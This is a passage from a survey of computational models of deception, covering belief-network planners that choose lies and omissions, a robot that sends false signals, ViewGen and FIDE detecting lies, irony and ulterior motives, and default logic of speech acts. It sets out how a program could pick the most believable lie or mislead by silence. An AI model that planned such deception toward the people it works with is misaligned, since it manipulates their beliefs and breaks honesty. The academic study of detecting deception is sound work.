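The lie about the floor is now the best choice, but only narrowly. If being caught would harm Jones beyond the failure of the lie, and she weighs that harm at more than about 0.05 of Pratt's belief, the truth about the sky is better. The table's value for the truth is also too low, because Pratt may raise the blind. Looking outside can only make a lie less believable, but it would lead him to accept the true remark every time instead of half the time. A 12 per cent chance that he looks at the sky is enough to put the true remark ahead of the lie about the floor.

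### Why the speaker needs to know how the recipient decides

The average drops follow a general rule. Write r for the recipient's probability of the target belief, and a and b for the probabilities he gives the stated evidence if the target is true and if it is false. Then

average drop = r × (1 − r) × (b − a)

For the dry floor, this is 0.6 × 0.4 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.192. A flat denial would certainly be false if it had rained and true if it had not, so its b − a is 1, the maximum. The claim about the floor is therefore 80 per cent as effective as the denial, and the remark about the sky 50 per cent, however sure Pratt initially was of rain. A statement about connected evidence is easier to accept than the denial, but its weaker effect on belief outweighs that advantage.

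This holds only for a recipient whose readiness to believe rises in proportion to plausibility. Suppose instead that Pratt accepts only statements above a certain plausibility, much as Ivan has a threshold for trusting the dealer, and that he is nearly sure of rain, at 0.9. The denial of rain now has a plausibility of 0.10, the dry floor 0.18 and the clear sky 0.35. If his threshold is 0.15, he rejects the denial but accepts that the floor is dry, and his belief in rain falls from 0.9 to 0.5. The remark about the sky would have lowered it only to 0.77. With a threshold of 0.05 Jones should deny the rain, and with one of 0.25 she should mention the sky. Only the threshold differs between these cases, so a speaker who knows all of the recipient's beliefs can still choose badly if she doesn't know how he decides what to accept. De Rosis and colleagues therefore require the speaker to plan around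 the recipient's criteria for believing as well as his beliefs.

Source informativity can reverse the order again. Suppose Pratt thinks there is only an even chance that Jones has been out on the terrace. If she has not, he assumes she guesses "dry" with the same probability that he gives to the floor being dry. Her claim that the floor is dry then lowers his belief in rain by half as much as before, to 0.371. But she has been sitting by an open blind and he is sure she can see the sky, so her remark about it lowers his belief to 0.36. The weaker evidence has slightly more effect because she is clearly in a position to have it. The lie would be worth telling only if she first persuaded him that she had probably been outside, which would take a second lie.

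All of this assumes that Pratt considers only whether Jones knows the facts, not whether she is honest. A recipient who suspected deceit would discount her statements differently, and might even find a claim more credible because it would be easy to check.

### Combining statements and leaving things out

Jones can make more than one statement. If she first says that the sky is clear and Pratt accepts this, his belief in rain falls to 0.36. The plausibility of a dry floor rises from 0.42 to 0.61, and that of a flat denial of rain from 0.40 to 0.64. A true remark that Pratt can verify has thus prepared him for a lie he might otherwise have rejected. If he then accepts that the floor is dry, his belief in rain drops to 0.059, almost as low as the denial would have taken it, though Jones has never mentioned rain. The calculation assumes that the floor and the sky are connected only through the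 rain. If Pratt thought that a clear sky also dried floors, a dry floor would be weaker evidence against rain.

A network can supply longer arguments in the same way, and researchers have used it for purposes other than deception. *Exploratory Interaction with a Bayesian Argumentation System*, by Zukerman, McConachy and colleagues, describes a program that generates arguments from belief networks and lets a user explore them. The program tracks which concepts are active during the interaction and uses probabilistic patterns and an argument grammar to put its arguments into ordinary language. A speaker could build a misleading argument by searching the same kind of network for a chain of evidence that leads away from the truth.

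That chain can consist entirely of true statements if the speaker leaves out the right ones. Jones knows that the sky is clear and that the floor is wet. If she reported both, Pratt's belief in rain would rise to 0.84, because the wet floor is stronger evidence for rain than the clear sky is against it. If she reports only the sky, it falls to 0.36. Her silence about the floor therefore makes a difference of 0.48, which is more than the impact of falsely saying that the floor is dry. If impact were measured from what Pratt believed before she spoke, it would be only 0.24.

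Sellers often rely on this kind of silence. In PRACMA, a sales-dialogue system that Jameson and colleagues developed in the mid-1990s, a seller chooses what to disclose to a buyer. A seller who makes only true statements need not worry about being caught in a lie, but still needs a picture of the buyer's beliefs, since the same fact about a car may put off one customer and not matter to another. If the buyer asks about an omitted fact, the seller must admit it, lie or refuse to answer. Pratt could put Jones in the same position by asking about the floor.

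Takahashi and Yokohama, in *On a Formal Treatment of Deception in Argumentative Dialogues*, base their account of persuasion on hidden knowledge. Each speaker has a predicted model of the opponent, and deception means concealing something the speaker knows. They use an abstract argumentation framework, a graph in which arguments attack one another and a rule determines whether each one is acceptable. This suits a debate in which one hidden objection would defeat the speaker's case, but it doesn't measure how far a listener has been persuaded. They define suspicious arguments as well as dishonest ones, so the framework also covers the listener's side of the exchange.

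### From what the recipient believes to what he does

Jones wants to change Pratt's estimate of the probability of rain only to keep him off the terrace while the cushions dry. Suppose that he will go out if his estimate is 0.3 or more. The remark about the sky lowers it only to 0.36, so he goes out and finds the cushions. The lie about the floor lowers it to 0.143, and he stays at his desk. If he is lazier and goes out only at 0.5 or more, the remark about the sky is enough to keep him inside, and the larger effect of the lies gains Jones nothing. The best change to aim for is often the smallest one that crosses the recipient's threshold for acting, because the speaker can then choose a more plausible and safer statement.

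Dias and colleagues describe two systems that account directly for the recipient's choices. In PsychSim, a simulation tool that Pynadath and Marsella described in 2005, agents choose actions for their expected reward, taking into account what they believe about other agents' beliefs, including what those agents believe about them. Messages are one way to influence those beliefs. Wagner and Arkin (2010) gave a robot a model of its target's available actions and how much the target values each outcome. The robot performs an action that sends a false signal, which changes the outcomes the target expects and leads the target to act in the robot's favour. Wagner and Arkin found that how much the robot knew about its target affected whether the deception succeeded.

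By working with outcomes in this way, Jones could have predicted which of her statements would keep Pratt indoors. Besides his beliefs and how he decides what to accept, she would also have needed to know how much he minds wet cushions and how much he minds getting up.

### Whose beliefs are in the model?

The example supplied Jones with Pratt's probabilities, but a program needs a source for its recipient's probabilities. Dias and colleagues object that the speaker in Mouth of Truth acts as if the recipient had the same beliefs and reasoning rules as the speaker. They conclude that neither Mouth of Truth nor GOLEM bases deception on an explicit model of other agents.

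A speaker cannot model the recipient by copying its own network completely. Jones is certain that it rained. If she assumed Pratt was equally certain, r would be 1, r × (1 − r) would be zero, and no statement about the floor or the sky could change his belief. A speaker that plans to change a belief therefore has to represent the recipient's degree of belief in the target separately from its own. The objection makes most sense when applied to the rest of the network, especially the links. De Rosis and colleagues include the recipient's criteria for believing in the speaker's planning, but a speaker can allow for those criteria and still apply them to a copy of its own network.

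Copying the links can weaken an indirect lie or even make it backfire. Suppose Pratt knows, but Jones does not, that the gardener usually hoses the terrace on dry afternoons. Pratt therefore thinks the floor is wet with probability 0.8 even if it has not rained. Jones expects "the floor is dry" to lower Pratt's belief in rain from 0.6 to 0.143, but it would lower it only to 0.43. Pratt would also find the claim much harder to accept, since its plausibility is now 0.14 instead of 0.42. If the terrace also has an awning that rolls out when it rains, Pratt might expect a dry floor with probability 0.8 after rain and 0.3 otherwise. Hearing that the floor is dry would then raise his belief in rain from 0.6 to 0.8.

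The flat denial avoids this mistake because it does not depend on any link. Jones only has to be right about how likely Pratt is to believe it. An indirect lie spares her from contradicting him on the point that matters, but it relies on what he will infer, which is where she is most likely to assume that he thinks as she does. A cautious speaker could keep several versions of the recipient's network and average over them. Leaving the awning aside, if Jones thought Pratt was as likely as not to know about the gardener's hosing, she would expect the lie, if accepted, to leave his belief at 0.29. This is still lower than the remark about the sky would leave it, but no longer by much. Unlike Donald's single confidence figure, this method lets the speaker be unsure about one link.

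The objection also applies in part to Dias and colleagues' own planner, because their werewolf assumes its victims use the same inference rules it does. A rule such as "if the floor is dry, it did not rain" plays the same role as a link in a belief network. The werewolf also cannot represent a partly held belief, which a belief network represents easily.

### The imitation game and the evaluation

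De Rosis and colleagues applied their model to a simplified version of the imitation game, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950 to replace the question of whether machines can think. In the original game, an interrogator questions a man and a woman he cannot see and tries to work out which is which. The man tries to make him answer wrongly, and the woman tries to help him. Turing thought her best strategy was probably to tell the truth. *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test* recounts a later version in which a computer takes the man's place, the other player may be of either sex, and the interrogator has to identify the computer. The computer may do whatever it can to make him choose wrongly.

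The game suits a model of deception because its rules fix the target belief. The rules also put the speaker in a harder position than Jones, because the interrogator chooses the questions, so a player cannot pick the most convenient evidence, and the other player is also answering.

A second illustration, again with invented numbers, shows how much this matters. Suppose that the interrogator asks both players about their hair, one of the questions in Turing's own example. He thinks that a woman has long hair with probability 0.8 and a man with probability 0.2, and he begins with an even chance for each player. He also believes whatever the players tell him about their hair. The woman truthfully says that hers is long. The man, whose hair is short, has three options:

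| The man's answer | Interrogator's probability that the man is the woman |
|---|---|
| "My hair is short" (true) | 0.06 |
| He avoids the question | 0.20 |
| "My hair is long" (false) | 0.50 |

The lie leaves the interrogator with the belief he started with, so a planner that compared only his beliefs before and after would assign it no value. Relative to what he would have believed if the man had told the truth, the lie has an impact of 0.44. The speaker therefore has to predict what else the recipient will hear, and compare each statement with the alternatives rather than with the recipient's present belief. The man cannot do better than even odds on this question as long as the woman gives the same answer, and if she protests that she is the real woman, he can say the same.

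De Rosis and colleagues finish with an evaluation study, which they say allowed them to verify that their method was valid and to partly revise it. Because the study led to revisions, its results are evidence about the method before those changes, and the revised version needs its own test.

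## Telling a lie from a mistake or an ironic remark

Jones looks for a statement that will make Pratt believe what she wants him to, and Pratt has to infer her beliefs and aims from that statement. If he already knows that the meeting is in Room 9, he won't go to the wrong room when she says "Room 4", but he still has to decide whether to correct her, challenge her or laugh. ViewGen, which assumes by default that others share its beliefs, makes this decision by comparing the statement with what it already believes about the speaker.

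Afzal Ballim and Yorick Wilks developed ViewGen, and Lee and Wilks extended it to represent goals and intentions as well as beliefs. Its intended setting was medical counselling, where, as Lee points out in *Belief ascription in mixed initiative dialogue*, patients have private goals, which may include misleading the doctor at the expense of their own health.

### Building another person's view on demand

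ViewGen stores beliefs in nested boxes called environments. A viewpoint environment holds a particular person's beliefs, and the topic environments inside it each hold that person's beliefs about one topic. The outermost viewpoint is always the program's, so the environment for John's beliefs about the Earth holds what the program believes John believes about it.

The program stores its own beliefs and any beliefs of other people that differ from its own. It works out the rest when a conversation requires it. Ballim, Wilks and Barnden (1991), in *Belief Ascription, Metaphor, and Intensional Identification*, defend this approach by asking whether the reader already knows what Mr Gorbachev believes the US President believes about Colonel Qaddafi. Hardly anyone has an answer stored, though anyone can work one out. The idea goes back to Wilks and Bien (1983), in *Beliefs, Points of View, and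 Multiple Environments*, who computed one person's beliefs about another from their program's separate information about each person.

To build a viewpoint, ViewGen pushes the contents of an outer box into an inner one. In an example from Ballim and colleagues, the program plays a doctor who believes that John is six feet tall and not healthy, and who knows that John thinks he is healthy. When ViewGen builds John's view of himself, it includes his height but leaves out "not healthy" because John believes the opposite.

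Default ascription goes wrong with beliefs that few people share. Wilks, Barnden and Wang, in *Your Metaphor or Mine*, list technical expertise, self-knowledge and secrets as atypical beliefs that need separate treatment. For instance, a man knows how many fillings he has, but he should not assume that anyone except his dentist knows. Pratt can treat his own secrets as atypical beliefs, but he cannot do this with Jones's secrets because he does not know what they are.

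Stereotypical ascription can be based on situations as well as on roles such as doctor. For example, ViewGen assumes that people seeking information have the goal of finding it out. It also treats the two preconditions of informing as a stereotype that applies to anyone who informs Pratt of something. Contrary evidence can block the ascription of either precondition, just as it blocked "not healthy" for John.

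### Three readings of a statement the recipient disbelieves

In ViewGen's notation, `bel(Pratt, P)` means that Pratt believes P, and `goal(Jones, P)` means that Jones wants P to be true. Let P be "the meeting is in Room 4". Pratt believes not-P, and Jones tells him P. He now tries to ascribe two things to her:

- `bel(Jones, P)`: she believes it.
- `goal(Jones, bel(Pratt, P))`: she wants him to believe it.

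How he reads her statement depends on what he already believed about her:

| Reading | Pratt's earlier belief about Jones | In notation |
|---|---|---|
| Mistake | She thinks it is Room 4 | `bel(Pratt, bel(Jones, P))` |
| Deception | She thinks it is not Room 4 | `bel(Pratt, bel(Jones, not(P)))` |
| Implicature | She thinks it is not Room 4, and she knows that he knows she thinks so | The deception belief, plus `bel(Pratt, bel(Jones, bel(Pratt, bel(Jones, not(P)))))` |

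An implicature, in Grice's terminology, is something that a speaker conveys without stating it. Irony is one kind.

If Jones is mistaken, Pratt ascribes to her both a false belief, P, and the goal of getting him to believe it too. If he has evidence that she disbelieves P, he ascribes only the goal. ViewGen then adds a further goal, `goal(Jones, bel(Pratt, bel(Jones, P)))`, which means that she wants him to think she believes P. Lee considers this goal essential to deception.

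An ironic remark can be identified by ruling out a lie and a mistake. A liar must think the recipient does not know she disbelieves what she says. If Jones tells Pratt that P, but knows that he knows she disbelieves it, she cannot expect to fool him. Nor is she mistaken, since she does not believe P herself. She must therefore mean something other than what she said and expect him to work out what it is.

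Each interpretation calls for a different response. In Lee's sample dialogue, a patient says "stomach" when he means his whole abdomen. The program has a stereotype of patients who use the word loosely, so it doesn't need to correct him. The patient then says he was told that his kind of pain is never serious. This mistake is dangerous, so the program interrupts the diagnosis to correct it. If the program flags a statement as a possible lie, it starts from the beliefs it has ascribed to the speaker, assumes she expects the lie to work, and searches for a plan that leads from there to a goal someone like her might have.

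Pratt would have rejected "Room 4" without the deception rule, even if he had thought Jones was honest. The rule applies only when he already believes that the meeting is not in Room 4, and ViewGen does not let a recipient accept a statement that contradicts his existing beliefs. He does learn from the rule that Jones wanted to mislead him, which may help him with whatever she says next.

### David and the deleted sub-directory

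The main worked example for irony is a two-line exchange. ViewGen announces that it has just deleted a sub-directory, and a user called Simon replies, "David will be happy." The program believes that deleting a sub-directory makes David unhappy, and that Simon believes this too. It interprets the reply as follows:

1. Simon has just heard the announcement, so his viewpoint contains the deletion.
2. His reply is an act of informing. The program therefore tries to ascribe to him the belief that David will be happy, and the goal that the program believe it.
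3. The first ascription fails. The deletion and the rule about David are both in Simon's viewpoint, and together they imply that David will not be happy. This gives `bel(Program, bel(Simon, not(happy(David))))`, so Simon is not mistaken.
4. The program simulates Simon's view of the program. Simon would ascribe the rule about David to it, and would expect it to apply the rule. This gives `bel(Program, bel(Simon, bel(Program, not(happy(David)))))`, so Simon cannot be hoping to deceive it.
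5. The program looks for a goal that the reply could serve. It finds a stereotypical one, which is that Simon wants it to believe that David will not be happy.
6. This goal blocks the second ascription from step 2, because Simon cannot also want the program to believe the opposite. Simon satisfies neither condition for informing, so the program takes him to mean the reverse of what he said.

Simon has to rely on the program to go through all this, because the literal effect of his words doesn't convey that David will be unhappy. Field and Ramsay's *How to change a person's mind* describes a planner that can handle such cases from the speaker's side. It can achieve goals that follow from the effects of its actions, even when they match none of those effects.

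The interpretation omits Simon's reproach to the program, which most people would hear in the reply. Utsumi's 1996 theory of irony can account for this reproach, because it treats irony as a combination of an allusion, an insincere utterance and an emotional attitude. A listener can infer any one of these from the other two. However, Utsumi gives no method for telling deliberate, open insincerity from deception or error, whereas ViewGen does.

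Step 4 also falls one level of belief short of the condition in the table. It establishes that Simon thinks the program knows how David will feel, but the table requires Simon to think the program knows what *Simon* believes about how David will feel. One more default ascription would usually close this gap, but not always. Suppose Jones wants an excuse for missing the meeting. She knows that it is in Room 9 and that Pratt knows this too, but she thinks he is unaware that anyone has told her. She says "See you in Room 4" so that he will later blame her absence on a mix-up. If Pratt has heard that she knows the room, the belief from step 4 would lead him to take her remark as a joke. The table's condition would avoid this mistake, as long as he realises that she thinks her knowledge is secret.

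### A speaker who expects to be thought ironic

Now suppose David has privately asked Simon to get rid of the sub-directory, and Simon wants the program to waste time restoring it. Simon again says, "David will be happy." This time he believes it, but he expects the program to take the remark as irony and conclude the opposite.

This double bluff deceives ViewGen. Its beliefs are the same as before, so it follows the same six steps to the same reading. Only Simon's beliefs and aims have changed, and the program has no direct access to those. No rule that uses only the program's beliefs and Simon's words could tell the two cases apart.

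Knowing more about Simon would not be enough for the program to recognise the bluff. Suppose it has heard that he expects David to be pleased, but still thinks he is wrong. It then believes not-P and believes that Simon believes P, which the table classifies as a mistake. The program would also have to work out that Simon wants it to think he does not believe his own statement. The table's deception rule covers only speakers who disbelieve what they say and want to hide this, so it cannot apply to Simon.

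Distrusting Simon would not help the program either, because it would still believe that David was unhappy. Sergei's trick depends on a suspicious listener, since he told Natasha the truth expecting her to disbelieve him. Simon's trick works whether or not the listener trusts him, because the listener already believes what Simon wants them to keep believing. A speaker with ViewGen's abilities might even plan such a bluff, since Lee and Wilks let the program simulate other agents' planning at any depth of nesting.

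Default ascription creates a related problem with ordinary lies. In ViewGen's standard example of deception, David tells the program that Mark isn't there. The program believes that Mark is there, and that David knows it. But if it then simulates David's view of the program, as it did with Simon, it will suppose by default that David expects it to know about Mark. It would conclude that David could not expect to deceive it, and would start looking for a joke. Evidence that David thinks the program doesn't know about Mark should prevent this. Pratt's question to Jones about the meeting is similar evidence. If Jones had volunteered "Room 4", Pratt would have had less reason to treat it as a lie.

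### Why most lies would get past these rules

Detecting deception means inferring a plan that the speaker would rather keep hidden. ViewGen's designers conceded that a program will usually lack the nested beliefs it needs to do this in a real case, and that their definition of deception is too strict for all but the simplest cases. They mainly saw the definition as a way to rule deception out, so that the program could go on to look for an implicature.

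The amount that Pratt needs to know in advance shows how strict the definition is:

| What Pratt knows beforehand | What the rules do when Jones says "Room 4" |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the room | Accept that she believes it; he believes it too if he trusts her |
| The meeting is in Room 9 | Find a conflict, but cannot tell a lie from a mistake |
| The meeting is in Room 9, and Jones knows this | Identify a deception or an implicature |

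People usually lie to someone in the position of the first row, where the rules for deception never apply. In the second row, if Pratt filled the gap by ascribing his own belief about Room 9 to Jones, he would call everyone who disagreed with him a liar. ViewGen avoids this by requiring explicit evidence that the speaker disbelieves the statement.

Even explicit evidence can be out of date. Suppose that Jones and Pratt read yesterday's notice together, and it gave Room 4. This morning the organiser tells Jones about the move, and she tells Pratt, "It's in Room 9." Pratt believes that it is in Room 4, and has good evidence that Jones believes this too. He therefore does not ascribe to her the belief she has just stated, and classes her honest, correct statement as deceptive. The rule assumes that people do not change their minds between the time Pratt forms a belief about them and the time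 they speak. *Belief ascription under bounded resources* (Alechina and Logan, 2010) shows that errors of ascription are hard to eliminate in general. Agents with limited memory and computing power are not guaranteed to ascribe beliefs correctly, even in the limit, though the paper also proposes a solution for such agents.

Pratt's own error contributes to this false alarm, because ViewGen uses the recipient's beliefs as its standard of truth. *Formalizing the Moral Evaluation of Speech Acts* (2026) separates honesty from truth. A statement is honest if the speaker believes it, which is still the sincerity condition for informing, and true if it matches a separate record of the environment. This gives four categories, including an honest falsehood, which is a mistake, and a dishonest truth. Jones's directions would be a dishonest truth if the meeting had moved back to the room she names and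 she did not know. ViewGen's table has no row for a dishonest truth, because all three readings require Pratt to disbelieve the statement.

The designers add that a deceiver can prepare for a lie earlier in the conversation. Suppose Jones lies to Pratt over coffee, saying she hasn't looked at her messages all day, and he has no reason to doubt her. When she later says "Room 4", he knows about Room 9 but has evidence that she does not, so he decides that she is mistaken. ViewGen examines the conditions of one speech act at a time, so the first lie changes how it interprets the second.

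A deceiver may also take control of the conversation and steer it away from the subject. A separate test in ViewGen compares the speaker's apparent plan with the shortest plan for the same goal. If the speaker's plan is longer, ViewGen looks for a further goal that would explain the extra steps. In Lee's example, a patient changes the subject unnecessarily to avoid a difficult question and intends the listener to notice the avoidance. A deceiver would instead try to make the new subject look like the natural next step, and the test would not detect the change if it added no steps to the plan.

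### Withdrawing the inference from statement to belief

ViewGen checks for contrary evidence before it ascribes a belief, and C. Raymond Perrault built a similar precaution into a logic of speech acts. His chapter *An Application of Default Logic to Speech Act Theory* (1990) starts from the observation that what people believe after an utterance depends on what they believed before it, a dependence that earlier theories had underemphasized. It uses Reiter's default logic, in which a typical rule has the form "if p, and if q is consistent with everything else, conclude q". A new premise can therefore remove an old conclusion, which never happens in ordinary logic.

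The reason for using defaults, as Perrault, in *Towards a Semantic Theory of Discourse*, explains, is that utterances convey attitudes by convention, but the speaker need not have those attitudes. Irony and insincerity both depend on this. Appelt and Konolige, in *A Practical Nonmonotonic Theory for Reasoning about Speech Acts*, give the two default rules at the centre of the theory:

- **Declarative:** if someone says P, that person believes P.
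- **Belief transfer:** if one agent believes that another believes P, the first believes P too.

A further rule lets agents apply these defaults inside their models of one another. Three other rules allow no exceptions: agents remember what they believed, go on believing it, and know about any action they have observed.

When Pratt hears Jones say "Room 4", the declarative rule leads him to conclude that she believes it, and belief transfer leads him to believe it himself. If he knows that she does not believe it, the first conclusion contradicts what he knows, so he draws neither. The sincerity assumption therefore holds only when he has no evidence against it. Without such evidence, he ends up with the same beliefs as if she were telling the truth.

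Jones does not come to believe her own lie, although she could under Cohen and Perrault's operators. She expects Pratt to believe that the meeting is in Room 4, but her own belief that it is in Room 9 persists and prevents his belief from transferring back to her. Appelt and Konolige found that this protection fails if she has no opinion. If she says "Room 4" at random without knowing where the meeting is, she concludes that Pratt now believes her, and by belief transfer she comes to believe it herself. She remembers having had no opinion, but this is consistent with having one now. A rule that ignorance persists would prevent this, but it would also prevent anyone from learning anything from a statement.

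The theory also has trouble with changes of mind. Because beliefs always persist, a recipient who begins by believing in Room 9 can never be persuaded to give it up. If the theory let beliefs lapse, it would support at least two incompatible sets of conclusions, one in which he keeps his belief and one in which he gives it up, and it would provide no way to choose between them. *The Ditmarsch Tale of Wonders* (van Ditmarsch, 2011), which presents a logic of lying, deals with this by defining different kinds of recipient. One believes everything he hears, even if it makes his beliefs inconsistent. A second believes only what is consistent with his present beliefs. A third believes everything but revises his other beliefs to fit. If Pratt believed in Room 9 and heard "Room 4", he would end up believing in both rooms if he were the first kind, in Room 9 if he were the second, and in Room 4 if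 he were the third. ViewGen's recipient is of the second kind.

Appelt and Konolige's solution ranks the sources of information. The lowest level of their system holds the strongest evidence, including any knowledge that the speaker is lying. The next level holds defaults about the effects of a statement, which apply unless the evidence below rules them out. Higher levels hold what each agent concludes about the other's beliefs. With suitable rules about what counts as evidence, a recipient can change his mind, and a speaker no longer comes to believe something just because she said it.

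Perrault's rules determine whether Pratt should withdraw the conclusion that Jones believes her statement. ViewGen also uses the blocked conclusion to decide between deception and irony. Wilks and colleagues also object that systems like Perrault's don't account for differences between individuals, such as who is an expert on what. But both approaches treat Pratt's belief about Jones as something he either has or lacks, so it either overrides her statement or has no effect on it.

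Jameson (1995), in *Logic Is Not Enough*, argued that uncertainty pervades the ascription of background knowledge, and developed a probabilistic method that uses belief networks and can work alongside a logical system. A small example with invented numbers shows what probabilities would change. Pratt knows that the meeting is in Room 9 and is 70 per cent sure that Jones has read the new notice. If she has read it, he thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that she would say "Room 4", as a lie or a joke. If she has not, he puts the chance at 90 per cent. When she does say "Room 4", the probability that she has read the notice becomes

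(0.7 × 0.05) / (0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.9) = 0.115

Pratt first thought that Jones probably knew about the move, but her statement is good evidence that she did not. If ViewGen had recorded his initial opinion as a plain belief, it would have ruled out a mistake. With these numbers, Pratt would have to be about 95 per cent sure that Jones had read the notice for a lie or a joke to be more likely than a mistake.

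## Inferring a speaker's ulterior motive

ViewGen's rules can lead Pratt to conclude that Jones is trying to mislead him about the room, but what he should do next depends on her reason. He should hurry to Room 9 if she wants him to miss a vote on his budget, but he might play along if she is hiding his surprise party there. In *Mindreading Deception in Dialog*, Isaac and Bridewell (2014) treat this reason as the main thing for a recipient to infer. Their Framework for Identifying Deceptive Entities (FIDE) uses ViewGen's default ascription and adds a way to represent an ulterior motive, a goal that a speaker ranks above the norm of saying only what one believes.

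### Seven explanations for one remark

In Isaac and Bridewell's main example, Pratt is the speaker and Jones has to interpret him. Jones mentions at the office water cooler that their colleague Smith is about to become vice-president. Pratt replies that this is what comes of sucking up to old man Bartleby, the boss. Jones believes that Smith earned the promotion. If P is "Smith earned the promotion", Pratt has in effect said not-P. Any of seven states of mind could explain his remark:

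- False belief: Pratt saw Smith talking to Bartleby, misread the conversation, and is saying what he thinks.
- Ignorance: Pratt does not know why Smith got the job and is ashamed to ask, so he makes a claim to find out what Jones knows.
- Misspeaking: Pratt believes P and has no reason to deny it, but his words came out wrong.
- Lying: Pratt believes P, but wants to start a rivalry between Jones and Smith that might open the way for his own promotion.
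- Bullshit, in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense: Pratt neither knows nor cares whether his remark is true. He wants to seem well informed, or just enjoys an argument.
- Pandering: Pratt thinks that Jones resents Smith, and says what Jones wants to hear so that Jones will think better of him.
- Paltering: Pratt knows that Smith earned the promotion, but also that Smith flatters Bartleby. He truthfully mentions the flattery so that Jones will draw the wrong conclusion.

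Evidence would help Pratt if he were mistaken or ignorant, but not if he were bullshitting, because a bullshitter only needs his story to be coherent. If Pratt is lying, Jones needs to find out why, especially if Pratt is his superior. In that case, the lie might be a hint that Pratt expects more flattery himself, or that he wants Jones to keep quiet about the promotion at the next staff meeting.

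### Representing a motive

FIDE gives each agent a model with two partitions, one for beliefs and one for goals. The outermost model is Jones's model of himself. Its belief partition links to his model of Pratt, which contains what Jones thinks Pratt believes and wants. Pratt's goal partition can link to another model of Jones, as Pratt would like him to be. If Jones thinks Pratt is lying, this innermost model contains the belief not-P. In FIDE's notation, Jones's view of Pratt's aim is `(B Jones (G Pratt (B Jones not(P))))`, where B stands for belief and G for goal.

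Default ascription makes ignorance awkward to represent. If Jones left P out of his model of Pratt, Pratt would inherit it. FIDE therefore has a marker, `ig(P)`, which blocks the inheritance of P just as `not(P)` does. Because the marker is one of Pratt's beliefs, he is aware that he doesn't know whether P is true. FIDE cannot represent someone who has never thought about P.

FIDE represents norms as "ethical goals". It ascribes these to everyone by default, but other goals can override them. Isaac and Bridewell use only one, which they call T: say P only if you believe P. This is Grice's rule against saying what one believes to be false. If Pratt ranks a goal X above T, his goal partition also contains `defeat(X, T)`, which lets him break the norm whenever doing so serves X. X is then an ulterior motive. It need not be secret or lead to a false statement. A patient who would lie to get a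 painkiller has an ulterior motive even if he really is in pain.

### The classification and its paltering row

Jones can now classify the remark by asking whether Pratt has an ulterior motive and what Pratt believes about P. For pandering, he also needs to consider what Pratt thinks Jones believes. Isaac and Bridewell set out the combinations in a table of nine rows, which reduces to three:

| What Jones thinks Pratt believes | No ulterior motive | Ulterior motive | Ulterior motive, and Pratt thinks Jones believes not-P |
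|---|---|---|---|
| P | Misspeaking | Lying | Lying or pandering |
| Neither: `ig(P)` | Ignorance | Bullshit | Bullshit or pandering |
| not-P | False belief | Paltering | Paltering or pandering |

The last column is only an approximation, because pandering depends on what the speaker thinks the recipient wants him to believe. Isaac and Bridewell give the example of a politician who praises Michigan's trees at a fundraiser in Detroit. He is pandering if he says it because he thinks the audience wants him to find the trees beautiful, whether or not anyone there finds them beautiful. FIDE can represent this with one more level, in which Jones believes that Pratt believes that Jones wants Pratt to believe not-P. The table would miss the pandering when a friend praises a nervous singer's bad performance. The friend knows that the singer knows he sang badly, but the singer still wants his friend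 to have enjoyed it.

The paltering row has a more serious problem. In the water-cooler example, the paltering Pratt knows that Smith earned the promotion, so he believes P and belongs in the row for lying. He fits the paltering row only if P is about the flattery instead. Jones would then have to believe that Smith never flattered Bartleby, and Pratt would be correcting him. Isaac and Bridewell recognise that a paltering remark's literal meaning differs from what it conveys, but their table includes only one proposition.

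The table can also put a sincere but mistaken speaker in this row. Suppose Pratt thinks that Smith owes the promotion to flattery, and wants to turn Jones against Smith so much that he would have made the remark even if he had thought it false. He believes not-P and has an ulterior motive, so the table classifies him as paltering. But he is not using a truth to mislead anyone. His remark is false, as far as Jones can tell, and he wants Jones to believe only what he believes himself.

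If Pratt has the same selfish aim but would never lie for it, the aim does not defeat T, and his case is one of false belief. This Pratt and the one who would lie say, believe and want the same things. They differ only in what they would have said if they had believed P. To tell them apart, Jones would need to know how Pratt behaved on another occasion when honesty and ambition conflicted.

### The patient who asks for Vicodin

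In *Recognizing Deception*, Bridewell and Isaac (2011) introduced an earlier version of the framework with a medical example. A patient in an emergency department complains of a terrible headache. When the physician asks whether he has tried Tylenol, he says he is allergic to it and adds that Vicodin helped last time. Tylenol is a brand of acetaminophen (paracetamol). Vicodin combines acetaminophen with hydrocodone, a narcotic, so someone allergic to Tylenol should not be able to take it.

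Bridewell and Isaac had not implemented the framework, but they worked out how three physicians would represent this conversation. A naive physician stores everything she hears as fact. She decides to give the patient Vicodin, then infers that he is allergic to it, which contradicts her belief that it helped him. She could avoid the problem by offering ibuprofen, but she would still learn nothing about him.

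A sceptical physician has heard from a nurse that her patient is a known addict. She stores each of his statements, as something he wants her to believe, in a model of herself inside her model of him. She can then reason as the trusting doctor he hopes for would. That doctor would prescribe Vicodin, so the physician can see what the patient's statements would achieve if she believed them.

Most people are neither so naive nor so sceptical, so the third physician starts out trusting and becomes suspicious when two conditions hold:

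1. She finds a contradiction in what she has accepted from the patient.
2. His statements could serve more than one unrelated goal. Vicodin relieves pain, as Tylenol does, but it also intoxicates.

She moves everything that depends on what the patient told her out of her own beliefs and into the inner model. She keeps her own goal of treating him, because it comes from her job, not from anything he said. She then infers that he wants to be intoxicated, concludes that he is seeking drugs, and decides to treat him by recommending rehabilitation.

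Bridewell and Isaac require both conditions because a physician who suspected everyone with a possible motive would seem paranoid. They contrast the patient with another who claims to be allergic to Advil but says that Motrin helped. Both drugs are ibuprofen, so he contradicts himself in the same way. But neither is a narcotic, so the physician has no reason to suspect an ulterior motive and can conclude that the patient is confused.

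But people can confuse Tylenol with Vicodin for the same reasons that they confuse Advil with Motrin. An honest patient who did so would look like an addict only because Vicodin also has effects that addicts seek. The second condition establishes only that someone might have a motive for saying these things, not that this patient has one. A better-informed drug seeker could claim to be allergic to ibuprofen instead, which would not contradict his request for Vicodin.

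A motive can also be too obscure to infer. In Münchausen by proxy, a caretaker invents or causes illness in someone in her care, often a child, and seeks unnecessary medical treatment. In Bridewell and Isaac's example, a mother reports that her daughter has constant sinus trouble and headaches, and has seen three doctors and had two operations. The physician finds nothing wrong, but the mother asks for an x-ray. She probably does not want the x-ray for its own sake, or to harm her daughter, so the physician cannot tell what her motive is. In Bridewell and Isaac's account, the physician infers from her insistence that she wants an unnecessary test, then concludes that she has Münchausen by proxy, and only then that she has been lying. With the drug seeker, the physician recognises the lie first and reaches the diagnosis from it. In 2014 Bridewell and Isaac still listed Münchausen by proxy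 among the cases they could not fully characterise, because such caretakers do not know their own motive.

### A six-step recipe

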